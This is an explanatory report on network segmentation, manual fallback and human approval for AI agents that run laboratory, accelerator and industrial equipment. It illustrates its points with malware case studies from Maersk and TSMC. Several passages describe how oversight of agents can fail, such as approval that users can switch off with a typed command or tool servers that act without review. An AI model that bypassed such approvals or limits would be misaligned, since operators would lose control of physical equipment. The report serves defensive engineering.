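# Network segmentation and manual fallback for laboratories and industrial systems run by AI agents

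## What are these systems, and what do segmentation and manual fallback mean?

Network segmentation means dividing a computer network so that only specified traffic can pass between its parts. Manual fallback means that people keep operations going without the normal control software, at reduced output if necessary. Factories, power stations and waterworks have long relied on both because a computer fault there can wreck equipment or hurt someone. Automated laboratories and warehouses carry the same risk. Some of the commands in all of these places now come from AI agents, which are software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools, with limited human direction.

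Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, a standard American reference, in September 2023. NIST counts not only heavy industry's systems as OT but also a building's ventilation and the badge readers on its doors.

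### One command, from plan to heater

In a laboratory that grows animal cells, a planning program (possibly an AI agent) calculates that a vessel of nutrient liquid has to be at 37 °C by nine tomorrow morning. The program is not connected directly to the heater, so it sends a job to the supervisory system, the software and screens operators use to watch and command many controllers. (Pipelines and power grids use a kind called SCADA, built for equipment spread over long distances; a refinery on one site typically uses a distributed control system.) At eight o'clock the supervisory system turns the job into a target value, or set point, and sends it to a programmable logic controller.

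A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs fixed logic and commands actuators such as heaters, pumps, valves and motors. This one reads the thermometer in the vessel, compares the reading with 37 °C, adjusts the heater and starts again. According to NIST, each cycle of such a control loop can take from milliseconds to minutes. The supervisory system above the PLC also collects the reading at intervals (NIST's examples are 5 and 60 seconds), displays it and stores it. The planning program can then schedule the next step.

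The control loop at the bottom can run without the programs above it. If the planning program crashes after sending the set point, the PLC will normally still heat the vessel to 37 °C and hold it there. But the PLC would follow a set point of 73 °C in the same way. Unless someone has programmed a limit, the loop cannot distinguish an intended value from a typing error, an intruder's command or an agent's mistake. The loop and the programs above it also depend on the thermometer. If it reads three degrees low, the vessel ends up three degrees too hot while the screen shows 37 °C.

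The usual way to describe this path is the Purdue model, which divides an industrial site into layers. The version below follows the guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) that CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, wrote with seven partner agencies.

| Purdue level | What sits there | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | The planning program |
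| 3 | Site-wide supervision, production scheduling, stored readings | The job queue and the temperature record |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | The operators' screen, which sends the set point |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC |
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | The thermometer and the heater |

CISA and ASD's ACSC also note that predictive models, such as those that detect a failing bearing, typically work at levels 0 to 3, while large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data that has left the OT network. An agent that schedules laboratory work doesn't fit this division well, because it runs at the upper levels but its choices take effect at the lower ones. The agencies advise owners to limit active control of OT by AI without a human in the loop. NIST advises setting firewalls, which pass or drop network traffic by rule, to permit connections only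 between adjacent levels, so that a level 4 machine cannot connect directly to levels 2, 1 or 0. Under that rule, the agent's job has to go through level 3, which makes the path longer and easier to inspect but does not close it.

### Why OT differs from office computing

NIST estimates that office IT lasts three to five years and OT 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, so much OT equipment predates the threats it now faces. Older controllers may lack password protection, encryption and error logs, and may not have the memory to add them. If a controller does not check who sent a command, any machine that can reach it can in effect operate it. Isolation used to make up for these weaknesses, because early OT ran proprietary protocols on its own networks. Owners later replaced these with cheap standard networking and connected their OT to office networks.

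Repair is also slow, because a continuous process may not survive an interruption and its owners have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. Security updates have to wait for those outages, and the manufacturer may no longer issue any. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (2026), from the UK National Cyber Security Centre and its partners, tells owners to treat obsolete products as untrusted. It regards the network boundary as the primary defence against outside threats because so much OT is difficult to update or replace.

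IT also puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first, while OT puts human safety first, followed by protection of the process. NIST writes, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." For example, locking a screen after three wrong passwords is sensible in an accounts department but hazardous on a panel that an operator needs during a pressure surge.

### Dividing the network, and blocking the action

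On an undivided, or "flat", network, a contractor who logs in remotely to service one machine can reach all the others, as in an example from NCSC. Malware on the contractor's laptop can reach them too. Lateral movement is the spread of an intruder or program from one compromised machine to others, and segmentation is the main measure against it. A common design puts a buffer network between the office and OT networks so that no traffic passes directly between them. Finer designs group equipment with similar security needs into zones and join the zones by controlled paths, or conduits. Devices between zones act only on traffic that crosses the boundary, so, as NIST points out, they do not stop lateral movement inside a zone.

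An air gap goes further, leaving a system with no network connection to any other. Separation means that two systems share no infrastructure. Isolation means that a site can disconnect and keep operating, which depends as much on what the site relies on as on how it is cabled.

A data diode physically lets data pass in one direction only. Because the hardware enforces the direction, a wrong setting cannot reopen the return path. NCSC stresses that a diode guarantees only the direction of flow and does not check the content. A diode that points outward from the laboratory lets temperature readings reach the office but lets no commands in, so an agent on the office side could analyse the laboratory but could not run it. NCSC classes as an anti-pattern, or a design to avoid, the workaround of adding a second diode pointing inward, with software on the trusted side to handle whatever arrives.

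Firewalls, air gaps and diodes act on network traffic, whereas an interlock is a mechanism that blocks or stops an action when a physical condition is unsafe. For example, a centrifuge with an interlock will not spin while its lid is open. Cell-culture incubators do something similar with carbon dioxide injection. *A Simple and Low-Cost Monitoring System to Investigate Environmental Conditions* includes gas-pressure traces from a working laboratory that show injection stopping when someone opens an incubator door.

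A safety instrumented system applies the idea to a whole process. Its separate sensors, logic and actuators bring the process to a safe state when it passes a limit. Builders traditionally kept this system physically apart from the ordinary control system so that a failure of one would not disable the other, though NIST notes that some newer products combine the two.

### Four kinds of intervention

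"Switching the AI off" and "going manual" can each refer to several different actions, and a site that has prepared for one may be unable to carry out another.

An emergency stop, as the European Commission describes it, consists of a control device and the components needed to stop a machine's hazardous functions "as quickly as possible, without creating any further risks". It protects people close to the machine, such as a worker whose sleeve is near the rollers, but it does not address how work resumes afterwards.

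A manual override is a person's power to stop or replace a single automatic command while the rest of the automation keeps running. The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines a narrow version for autonomous mobile machinery, a class that would include driverless warehouse trucks. A remote supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor may do this only when they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working.

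Returning to conventional automation means removing the AI while the PLCs and supervisory system keep the machines running on fixed rules or a fixed timetable. Nobody has to operate the equipment by hand. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask owners to set safety and performance limits in advance, so that equipment returns to non-AI control when the AI's outputs fall below them.

Manual fallback also removes the control software. NIST describes moving in stages from full automation to an "emergency operation", with less automation and more work for operators, and then to manual operation with no automation. NCSC wants designers to ask early whether work can continue by hand if connections fail, and whether there is a clear, tested procedure for doing so.

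CISA and ASD's ACSC mention conventional automation and manual operation together when they call for failsafes that "revert to traditional automation or manual", but the two need quite different preparation. Conventional automation can take over from a misbehaving agent, but it does not help when malware has taken over the supervisory system, because it runs on that system. Manual fallback still works without the software, provided the equipment has hand controls and people still know how to use them. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode those skills.

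### Why stopping is not always safe

"Off" is usually the safe state for a press or a robot arm, but it may not be for equipment that keeps something alive or frozen. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State sued a cleaning company for $1 million, claiming that a cleaner had cut the power to a −80 °C freezer and destroyed more than 20 years of cell cultures and other specimens (Associated Press report in Fortune, 2023). According to the complaint, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported it, the cleaner switched off the circuit breaker even though a notice on the door explained that the freezer was beeping because it was under repair and asked people not to move or unplug it. These are one party's allegations, but a loss like this can happen without malice or any software being involved.

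A cell-culture incubator is a harder case because it can harm cells by getting too hot or too cold. It is a heated cabinet that controls temperature, carbon dioxide and humidity. Thermo Fisher Scientific, which makes incubators, lists research, IVF and cell therapy among their uses. Cells typically need 37 °C, and a prolonged rise of a few degrees can significantly reduce their growth and survival, according to *Design considerations of benchtop fluid flow bioreactors for bio-engineered tissue equivalents*.

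We can estimate how much time each failure leaves. Suppose the room is at 21 °C and the incubator loses heat in proportion to the difference between inside and outside temperatures, with an assumed time constant of five hours (real cabinets vary). With the power off, the temperature after $t$ hours is $21 + 16e^{-t/5}$, which is 34 °C after one hour and 22 °C after a 14-hour night. Suppose instead that the heater sticks at full power, enough to hold the cabinet at 61 °C eventually. The temperature is then $61 - 24e^{-t/5}$, which passes 40 °C in about 40 minutes and reaches about 59 °C by morning.

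No culture survives a night with the incubator's heater stuck on, but many survive a night with it off. The review *From cold chain to ambient* summarises experiments in which four human cell lines were still about 80% viable after four days at 16–22 °C, while mouse embryonic stem cells were down to about 40%. An interlock that cuts off the heater at, say, 38.5 °C is therefore a good one even though cooling also harms cells, because overheating does harm within the hour and cooling usually takes days. Engineers call the time between the start of a fault and the harm it causes, if nobody intervenes, the process safety time. Here it depends on whether the incubator is overheating or cooling and on which cells are inside.

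An improvised rescue, such as moving cells from a dead incubator to a refrigerator, can make things worse. HeLa cells, one of the four lines above, were only about 50% viable after four days at 5 °C. *The analysis of viability for mammalian cells treated at different temperatures* likewise reports that storage at 1 °C or 5 °C significantly reduced survival and recovery. Other cells tolerate cold well; in one study in the review, a line of hamster ovary cells kept high viability for up to three weeks between 6 °C and 24 °C. A written procedure for manual fallback therefore has to name the cells it covers. Even if the cells survive, a temperature change can alter their metabolism enough to spoil a drug-toxicity test.

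Even a perfectly warm incubator does not hold a culture still. All the standard batch cultures in a synthesis cited by *Toward Best Practices for Controlling Mammalian Cell Culture Environments* drifted within a few days. Median dissolved oxygen fell as low as 7.3%, against a nominal 21%, and the liquid turned more acidic by a median of 0.43 pH units. If a robot normally changes that liquid, stopping the robot starts a clock. The four interventions come out very differently for the same cabinet:

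| Intervention | What it removes | What keeps the cells alive | What it demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop on the loading robot | All robot movement | The incubator's own controller, if the stop circuit leaves it powered | A restart before the liquid needs changing |
| Manual override | One command, such as a set point of 42 °C | The same controller, with a corrected set point | Someone who notices in time |
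| Return to conventional automation | The agent's schedule | The controller and a fixed feeding timetable | A timetable that matches the cells now inside |
| Manual fallback | The control software | Technicians with a thermometer, a spare cabinet and pipettes | Trained staff, in shifts |

### A fictitious site

Picture a company that develops a cell-based product, makes it and ships it from one address. The site is fictitious and its numbers are round for the sake of arithmetic. It has 120 networked machines, counting anything with a network address, from a desktop computer to a PLC, in six groups of 20:

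- the office, with its desktop computers, email and accounts
- the laboratory, with incubators, pipetting robots and analysers
- the production line, which fills and packs the product
- the warehouse, with driverless trucks and cold storage
- building services, which means ventilation, fire alarms and door locks
- utilities, which supply electricity, water, compressed air and carbon dioxide

One AI agent schedules work in the laboratory, the production line and the warehouse. It decides which cultures to grow, when the line should fill vials and which pallets the trucks should fetch, then sends these jobs to the supervisory systems there. Those three groups contain 60 machines, half the site's total.

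The agent has no role in the office, building services or utilities, but the groups it schedules depend on them. For example, the incubators need carbon dioxide from the utilities group. They may well share a single supply line, as three incubators did in the real laboratory with the pressure sensors.

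## What do AI agents already operate in laboratories, factories and warehouses?

The agent at the fictitious site decides what 60 machines do next. Real agents already write jobs for laboratory robots, and at two American particle accelerators they change the settings of working equipment. Engineers who build industrial control systems say that most agents in factories still only monitor machines and notify people.

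The harm a faulty agent can do depends on what it has permission to change, so we can rank agents by that permission. The table applies the ranking to the cell-culture incubator and a mistaken target of 42 °C.

| Authority | What the agent can do | What still stands between the mistake and the cells |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | See the temperature record | The agent has no means of acting |
| Advising | Recommend 42 °C to a technician | The technician, and everything below |
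| Writing schedules | Queue a job that asks for 42 °C | Checks in the supervisory system, and everything below |
| Changing set points | Send 42 °C to the PLC | Any limit in the PLC's program, and the interlock |
| Changing control logic | Rewrite the PLC's program, including its limit | An interlock that works without the PLC |

Researchers who write about autonomous science usually rank systems by something other than their control of equipment. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), for example, ranks them from "tool" to "analyst" to "scientist" by how independently they choose their questions. Systems that proposed antibody fragments against SARS-CoV-2, or new uses for existing drugs, rank high on that scale, but in terms of equipment they were only advisers, because people carried out all the physical experiments.

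### Reading and advising

Krans and Idzikowski (2026), in *Agentic AI in OT*, describe most industrial deployments as early investigations in which an agent watches for anomalies and a person decides what to do. In their example, an agent detects that a machine's failures correlate with the number of cycles it has run, not the time since its last service, and recommends a new maintenance schedule. Both are engineers at ACS, which designs and builds industrial equipment and controls. They name no plant, so their description is an informed impression rather than a count. They also report that engineers and operators are trying out AI tools on their own, often without clear rules on how those tools may interact with critical systems, so a company may not know how much authority its agents have.

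The Advanced Photon Source (APS) at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays to many experimental stations, or beamlines. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, report that most of what agents do on the accelerator itself is read-only. One agent searched two years of records for beam sensors that kept dropping out, separated brief glitches from real faults and listed the worst units for repair.

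Another agent looked for the source of a 60 Hz wobble in the beam. The accelerator does not store the fast measurements this needs, so the agent first had to configure and fire the trigger that records them. It found one magnet power supply that was much worse than the others, and staff have scheduled an inspection. Although the job was diagnostic, it involved a command to equipment, so a site that grants "read-only" access has to decide whether that access includes such commands.

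### Writing jobs for laboratory robots

Computers chose and ran experiments long before language models existed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to 1990. King's own robots, Adam and Eve, came later. Adam tested hypotheses about yeast genes, and Eve screened compounds for drug discovery. King considers Eve the ancestor of the self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses experiments, robots run them and the results guide the next choice.

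Coscientist, which Carnegie Mellon University described in *Nature* in December 2023, put language models in charge of that loop. It searched the internet and technical documentation, wrote code and ran automated chemistry equipment. Rock-Torcivia (2025), in *Is your lab up next for automation?*, reports that Coscientist optimised palladium-catalysed cross-couplings, a family of reactions that join carbon fragments, without human intervention. In 2024 the university and the company Emerald Cloud Lab also opened a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely through software. It can run more than 100 experiments at once. A cloud laboratory must accept outside commands to work, and a language model can send them through the same software as a human customer.

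OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, used this arrangement on a much larger scale when they connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory to cut the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the machinery of cells but without living cells. The system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*. The companies' paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports a 40% lower cost per gram than the previous best and 27% more protein per litre. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant.

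ManufacturingTomorrow reports that GPT-5 had internet access and a computer with data-analysis software during the trial, so the same program could read from the open internet and write the laboratory's jobs. R&D World describes the whole process as needing minimal human intervention. The scale may explain this, since 36,000 mixtures over six rounds is an average of 6,000 per round. A person who spent one minute on each would need 100 hours to approve a single round, so people can realistically approve a batch, or the rules for composing it, but not each mixture.

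At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State, the AutoLabs system translates a scientist's request into instructions for one robot that mixes, heats, stirs and filters samples. A person reviews the work before the robot starts. Scientists and engineers could otherwise spend weeks preparing such an experiment, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments*. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that in tests on five experiments of increasing difficulty, the final version produced instructions that loaded without fail for four, but the physical robot fully executed only two.

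AutoLabs also checks its protocols by passing them back to the language model, with or without a checklist. Checks without a checklist were better at catching wrong chemical amounts, but they sometimes added needless steps, such as extra water. A check by the same kind of model can introduce errors, which is a good reason to keep the human reviewer.

In two biology laboratories where AI agents plan the work, people still do some of the tasks. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, logic programs searched about 60,000 recorded relationships in yeast biology and produced 1,933 hypotheses. A language model then designed experiments and translated them into machine instructions. People still handled some of the physical tasks, according to *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them*, published by The Brighter Side of News. At Shanghai Jiao Tong University, several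 agents in the AutoDNA system coordinate more than 20 types of instrument. Staff there restock reagents, maintain the machines and supervise, according to *Inteligența artificială conduce singură un laborator din China*, a Romanian report by Playtech.ro. These tasks keep people on site, but restocking a machine does not give them practice at doing its work by hand.

Google researchers designed a system, VERID, to catch bad instructions in simulation. It keeps a continuously updated software model of the robot's work area, and every block of commands has to run successfully on a copy of that model before the robot receives it. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with dyed water in which an agent planned to lower eight pipette tips at once into a trough 71.2 mm long. The simulator rejected the move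 because the tips span at least 72 mm, and the agent switched to seven tips.

The simulator missed a different mistake because it tracks volumes, positions and time, and none of these showed an error. The agent was diluting dye in a row of small wells, and each transfer should have halved the concentration. The tips worked at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected, so about 70% of the dye carried over each time instead of 50%. The agent noticed the wrong readings but attributed them to poor mixing, and a person found the cause in a side-view video. Because the liquid was only dyed water, the mistake did little harm, and the researchers could also let an agent work unsupervised in one of their three studies.

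Companies are planning much larger installations. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that Lila Sciences has raised roughly half a billion dollars for robotic "AI science factories" and Periodic Labs has raised $300 million for materials research. They add that several of the best-funded efforts have published little peer-reviewed evidence, so for now these projects are mainly plans and weak evidence of what agents can run.

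### Changing settings at an accelerator

The Advanced Light Source (ALS) in Berkeley, California, is another accelerator that produces X-rays. More than 40 beamlines depend on it, and when the beam is interrupted, they usually lose at least 30 minutes and sometimes several hours. Its control system has over 230,000 channels, each carrying one reading or setting. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues connected a language-model agent to these channels and had it run an experiment (*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments*, 2025).

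The request, in ordinary English, was to find the range over which certain adjustable magnets had moved in the past three days. The agent was then to move each magnet from one end of its range to the other and back, measuring the beam's height at 30 positions. The agent drew up a complete plan, looked up the channel names and fetched the records. It wrote one program to calculate the ranges, one to move the magnets and take the measurements, and one to plot the results. The measurements took about an hour. The developers estimate that preparation took a few minutes instead of the several hours an expert would have needed.

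An operator had to approve every command that would change a setting. The generated programs ran in containers (isolated software environments) and reached the magnets through EPICS, a control system common at accelerators. The language model ran either on a computer inside the control-room network or at an outside provider, which the agent reached through a laboratory-managed gateway. Staff could use the agent from the control room or log in remotely.

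The agent runs on Osprey, a software framework from the same laboratory. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes how the framework separates read-only work from work that can change equipment. The framework can also show its whole plan to the operator, who can edit or reject individual steps. Users can change the approval settings with a short typed command while the system is running. Human approval at the ALS is therefore a software setting, and anyone who relies on it needs to know who can change it.

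Several accelerators now use Osprey, including the APS. Du and colleagues say the APS accelerator has one control system with a few million channels and no natural boundary for dividing it. Every beamline needs the accelerator, so an agent's actions on it could affect them all. Because the control system can't be segmented, Osprey checks each write against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each. The APS also restricts writes to established procedures. For example, an agent can run an existing routine that measures the quality of the electron beam. The agent selects the configuration, starts the magnet scan and returns the results, but it does not write the scan's logic. Osprey does not yet arbitrate when two agents try to use the same subsystem. Du and colleagues say this has caused no practical trouble so far because so few commands can change anything.

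### Isolated instruments with outside help

The beamlines at the APS are easier to divide than the accelerator. Du and colleagues recommend running each agent on a computer that can reach the instrument directly, usually one on an isolated private network. The language model must also be reachable from that network, either through Argonne's own service or on a local machine.

The paper describes one such agent at an X-ray microscope. A scientist asked for a fine scan around the centre of a boundary visible in earlier images. The agent located the boundary, fitted a straight line to it, calculated the centre and sent a single scan command. A separate program on another computer turned that command into the necessary movements.

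The agent also relies on software that identifies objects in images, which runs on a supercomputer elsewhere at Argonne. A computer with public network access sends the images out and puts the results in shared storage, where the instrument's software collects them. This is a sensible way to keep the instrument itself off the public network, but the shared storage still connects the two sides. Anyone who leaves it off the network diagram will overestimate how isolated the instrument is.

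An agent's commands can also skip human approval when one program relies on another to ask for it. At the APS, tool servers pass an agent's commands to instruments, and one of these servers acts as soon as it receives a command. Its developers deliberately left out an approval step because they wanted that step in the program the operator uses to communicate with the agent. Du and colleagues warn that if someone connects a different program that lacks the step, the equipment will move without review.

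### A language model as the temperature controller

In all of these cases, conventional software still runs the fast control loops. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, instead put a language model inside the loop. At Imperial College London, they set up two small electric heaters, pointed a fan at one, and had the model keep the average temperature at a target. In each cycle, the model proposed a power level for each heater. Other agents checked whether the power was within range and whether the proposal would bring the temperature closer to the target, and sent proposals that failed either check back for revision.

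The comparison was a PID controller, the standard method in industry. It calculates its output from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The table gives the average temperature error in degrees.

| Controller | Real heaters | Simulated heaters |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.82 |
| Two LLaMA models on a local computer | – | 1.88 and 2.12 |

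On the real heaters, performance was similar to PID control, as Vyas and Mercangöz say, but in simulation the best language model's error was about three times that of PID control. Some mistakes were basic. One answer gave both heaters equal power although one heater was already hotter, and another ignored heat loss. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may well avoid such mistakes.

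Delay is a separate problem. With the real heaters, the cloud-based model took 34 seconds on average to produce a decision and 73 seconds at worst. The heaters stayed on in the meantime, so the decision applied to a temperature that had already changed. The researchers avoided this in simulation by pausing the heaters while the model worked, which is impossible in a plant. Whether a half-minute delay matters depends on the process safety time. It would be harmless in the incubator with the stuck heater but could be far too long for a pressure surge.

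The same researchers also tested planning by giving models a map of a machine's possible states and the permitted moves between them, then asking for a route from a fault back to normal operation. GPT-4o always found a valid route within five corrections, but on the largest maps the checking software rejected one in five of its first proposals as invalid. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that such agents first advise a plant's supervisory system and receive direct control only later.

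The cases with enough published detail compare as follows.

| System | Highest authority | Where the model runs | Approval by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo (trial) | Writing schedules | Outside the laboratory, at OpenAI | Minimal intervention |
| AutoLabs at PNNL (trial) | Writing schedules | An OpenAI model, probably off site | Before the robot starts |
| X-ray microscope at the APS (in use) | Starting scans | Argonne's service or a local machine | Depends on the operator's program |
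| Osprey at the ALS (in use) | Changing set points with newly written programs | Control-room network or outside provider | Every change to a setting |
| Osprey at the APS (in use) | Changing set points within fixed routines | Commercial or local model | Depends on the write setting, within fixed limits |
| Imperial College heaters (experiment) | Setting heater power | OpenAI's cloud for the real heaters | None in each cycle, only software checks |

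### Control logic, factories and warehouses

None of these agents rewrites the program inside a working controller. The scripts at the ALS come closest, but they send settings to the controllers without changing the controllers' logic. Researchers have built tools that write PLC programs. Vyas and Mercangöz cite LLM4PLC (2024), which generates code from a description in ordinary language and corrects it using feedback from verification software. Letting an agent install such code on a running line would be a much bigger step. Krans and Idzikowski expect agents to test new logic in simulation first, and engineers to read the logs before the logic reaches real equipment. They expect unsupervised changes to control logic to come later, with people still overseeing hazardous processes.

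Research laboratories publish how their agents work, but companies that run plants and warehouses have less reason to do so. A lack of papers about agents in plants and warehouses is therefore only weak evidence that few are in use there.

The same scale applies to logistics. At the fictitious site, a bad schedule from the agent could leave frozen product on a loading dock even though every truck drives safely. An agent that only handled purchasing would have no connection to OT, but if it failed to reorder carbon dioxide, the incubators would run out. An agent's authority over equipment is a good guide to what it can break quickly, but is less useful for judging what it can interrupt over a week.

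### How laboratories differ from plants

A plant's equipment stays in place for years, so its owner can work out which machines need to communicate and block all other traffic. Laboratory staff rearrange equipment whenever the experiments change, and each new instrument may need a new connection. Firewall rules written for last month's experiment may block this month's, and staff who are tired of changing the rules may set them to allow almost all traffic.

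Many laboratory instruments also come with an ordinary computer that runs the manufacturer's software. Du and colleagues mention instruments that depend on outdated software libraries, and Delley and colleagues describe liquid-handling robots that need specialised programming in the manufacturer's system. The laboratory often cannot update or replace such a computer without losing the use of the instrument. In a university, the computer may also share a network with offices and students' laptops, whereas the APS keeps its instruments on isolated networks.

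It is also harder to say in advance which commands are safe. Lowering a pipette into an open plate is harmless, but the same command causes damage if someone has left the lid on. A fixed limit, such as a maximum incubator temperature, does not cover this because the danger depends on what is on the bench at that moment.

Large accelerators have machine-protection systems that work independently of the agent, but a benchtop robot often has only the limits in its own software. Du and colleagues tell developers to write limits into an agent's tools wherever the equipment does not enforce them, and not to rely on the agent for physical safety. On a robot without built-in limits, the limits in the agent's tools may be the last safeguard against a dangerous command.

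## How does malware travel from an office computer to a machine?

The limits in an agent's tools apply only to commands the agent sends. Malware (malicious software) or a person who breaks into the network can reach the same equipment by other routes. At the fictitious site, an attack might start on a bookkeeper's computer and reach an incubator.

Such an attack typically has five stages. The first is entry, when the bookkeeper installs an infected update or an outsider logs in with her password. The intruder or malware then steals more credentials. Computers can keep traces of the passwords people have used on them, so the bookkeeper's machine may hold the password of the administrator who repaired it last month. The third stage is lateral movement, in which the intruder or malware uses that password to access other office computers. The attack then crosses into OT, perhaps through a server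 that collects temperature records for the office. Finally, it affects equipment, for example by blanking the operators' screen, stopping a PLC or changing a set point to 42 °C.

### Worms and intruders

A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone directing it. Suppose a worm enters a flat network of 120 machines, and each infected machine infects one more every minute. The number of infected machines doubles each minute, so the worm reaches all 120 in about seven minutes ($2^7 = 128$). If each infection took ten minutes instead, the worm would need about 70 minutes. In both cases, staff who have to find someone to authorise a shutdown may well be too late.

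An intruder who moves through a network by hand needs days or months. This gives defenders more chances to notice, but it also gives the intruder time to learn which controller runs which machine. A worm spreads without this information wherever the network allows, including to companies that nobody meant to attack. Intruders can also combine the two methods by exploring by hand and then using a program to do the damage quickly.

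### Where office networks and OT meet

Most crossings exist for a good reason, and companies are reluctant to give them up. The fictitious site could have all of these:

- **Shared login services.** Servers called domain controllers decide who may log in to which computer. If the office and the laboratory share them, anyone who controls them can log in to both, and can also install software on every computer they manage.
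- **Remote access.** Staff and suppliers log in from outside through a gateway, which the whole internet may be able to reach.
- **Supplier laptops.** The technician who services the filling line brings a computer that last week was connected to another customer's plant.
- **Machines attached to both networks.** The server with the temperature records has a cable to the office and another to the laboratory. An intruder who controls it can relay traffic around the firewall.
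- **New equipment.** A pipetting robot may arrive with malware already on its computer, and staff may connect it without checking.

### NotPetya at Maersk, 2017

On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware disabled computers across Maersk, the Danish company that was then the world's largest container carrier. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study by Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), reconstructs the attack, relying heavily on reporting by the journalist Andy Greenberg.

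The attackers, whom the case study links to Russian military intelligence, first broke into a small Ukrainian software company. About 80% of businesses in Ukraine used its tax program. The attackers reportedly stole an employee's password, exploited a server that nobody had updated for four years, and hid a back door in the program's updates. Maersk had installed the program on a computer in Odessa because it had to file tax returns in Ukraine.

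From there NotPetya spread by itself. It exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had already corrected for newer versions of Windows. It also extracted passwords from each computer's memory and used them to log in to others, so it could infect even fully updated computers. Infected computers displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had built the malware to destroy data, and victims could not have recovered their data by paying.

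Maersk had no network boundary between its Ukrainian office and the rest of the company. Its IT managers had warned of outdated systems and insufficient segmentation, and the company had planned and budgeted for a redesign of its global network. According to Steinberg and colleagues, the redesign never began because it did not count towards the IT executives' pay.

NotPetya stopped work at 17 of Maersk's 76 ports. Crane operators could not load or unload, and terminal staff could not easily find out where each container had to go next. Refrigerated containers needed temporary power to keep their contents from spoiling. The ships were unharmed, and Maersk's *cyber attack update* (2017) confirmed that the crews were safe and could steer and communicate. After some days, employees at the affected ports turned to paper records and took orders through WhatsApp and their personal Gmail accounts.

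Maersk staff needed about two hours to disconnect the global network, far too long to stop a worm that spreads in minutes. They then found backups for most servers, but not for the roughly 150 domain controllers. Maersk had set these up to restore one another, which doesn't work when all of them fail. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several protections at once. One domain controller in Ghana had survived because a power cut had taken the office off the network. The connection there was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried it to Nigeria and a colleague flew it to Britain. With a single offline copy, Maersk would not have had to rely on one controller surviving by chance.

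Accounts of how long NotPetya disrupted Maersk differ because they measure different things. Maersk's chief executive, Søren Skou, said that affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days and that business was back to normal after two weeks. But Maersk's Los Angeles terminal was closed for longer, from 27 June to 1 July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). The company's chairman later said that it had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Steinberg and colleagues write that full recovery took nearly two months.

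Maersk estimated the cost at $250–300 million, with its container line hit hardest, according to Fox Business' *Maersk Slides to 3Q Net Loss After Booking Impairment Charge*. Some Maersk staff reportedly thought the estimate was too low, and it excludes losses to other businesses, such as the truckers who queued at the ports. The worm also infected Rosneft and Gazprom, two large Russian state-owned companies, which the attackers probably did not intend.

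### The infected tool at TSMC, 2018

The infection at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, started on the factory side, without involving an office computer. On the evening of 3 August 2018, a virus began to spread among its production machines. In a statement two days later, TSMC (2018) blamed a mistake made while installing software for a new machine. The virus spread as soon as staff connected that machine to the company network.

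In its annual report for 2018, TSMC acknowledged that the new equipment had contained malware without the company's knowledge. It was a variant of WannaCry, a worm that exploited the same Windows flaw as NotPetya. WannaCry had infected more than 200,000 users in over 150 countries the year before, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft had released patches more than a year earlier, but they do not protect production machines that nobody has updated.

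Liberty Times Net reports that staff should have scanned the tool on an isolated system before connecting it. Chief executive C.C. Wei attributed the incident entirely to a failure to follow protocol. The skipped scan let the worm in, but it reached other plants over TSMC's private network, and the company acknowledged in its annual report that its firewall controls did not effectively stop it. A private network keeps outsiders away, but without internal boundaries it does not contain malware that is already inside.

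TSMC had recovered about 80% of the affected tools by the afternoon of 5 August and the rest by 6 August. The plants that made the most advanced chips took the longest. SecurityWeek describes a two-day halt in production, but TSMC reported a narrower disruption, with interruptions to certain equipment and a degree of infection that varied by plant.

The virus cost TSMC NT$2,596 million, or about US$85 million. This was less than half the preliminary loss of NT$6,100 million that the same accounts report from a batch of substandard chemicals, which contaminated wafers the following January.

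TSMC responded with an automated system that blocks the installation of unprotected tools and with stronger controls on traffic between tools and between plants. The automated check is the more relevant measure for laboratories because they connect new equipment far more often than plants do.

### Energy sites in Poland, December 2025

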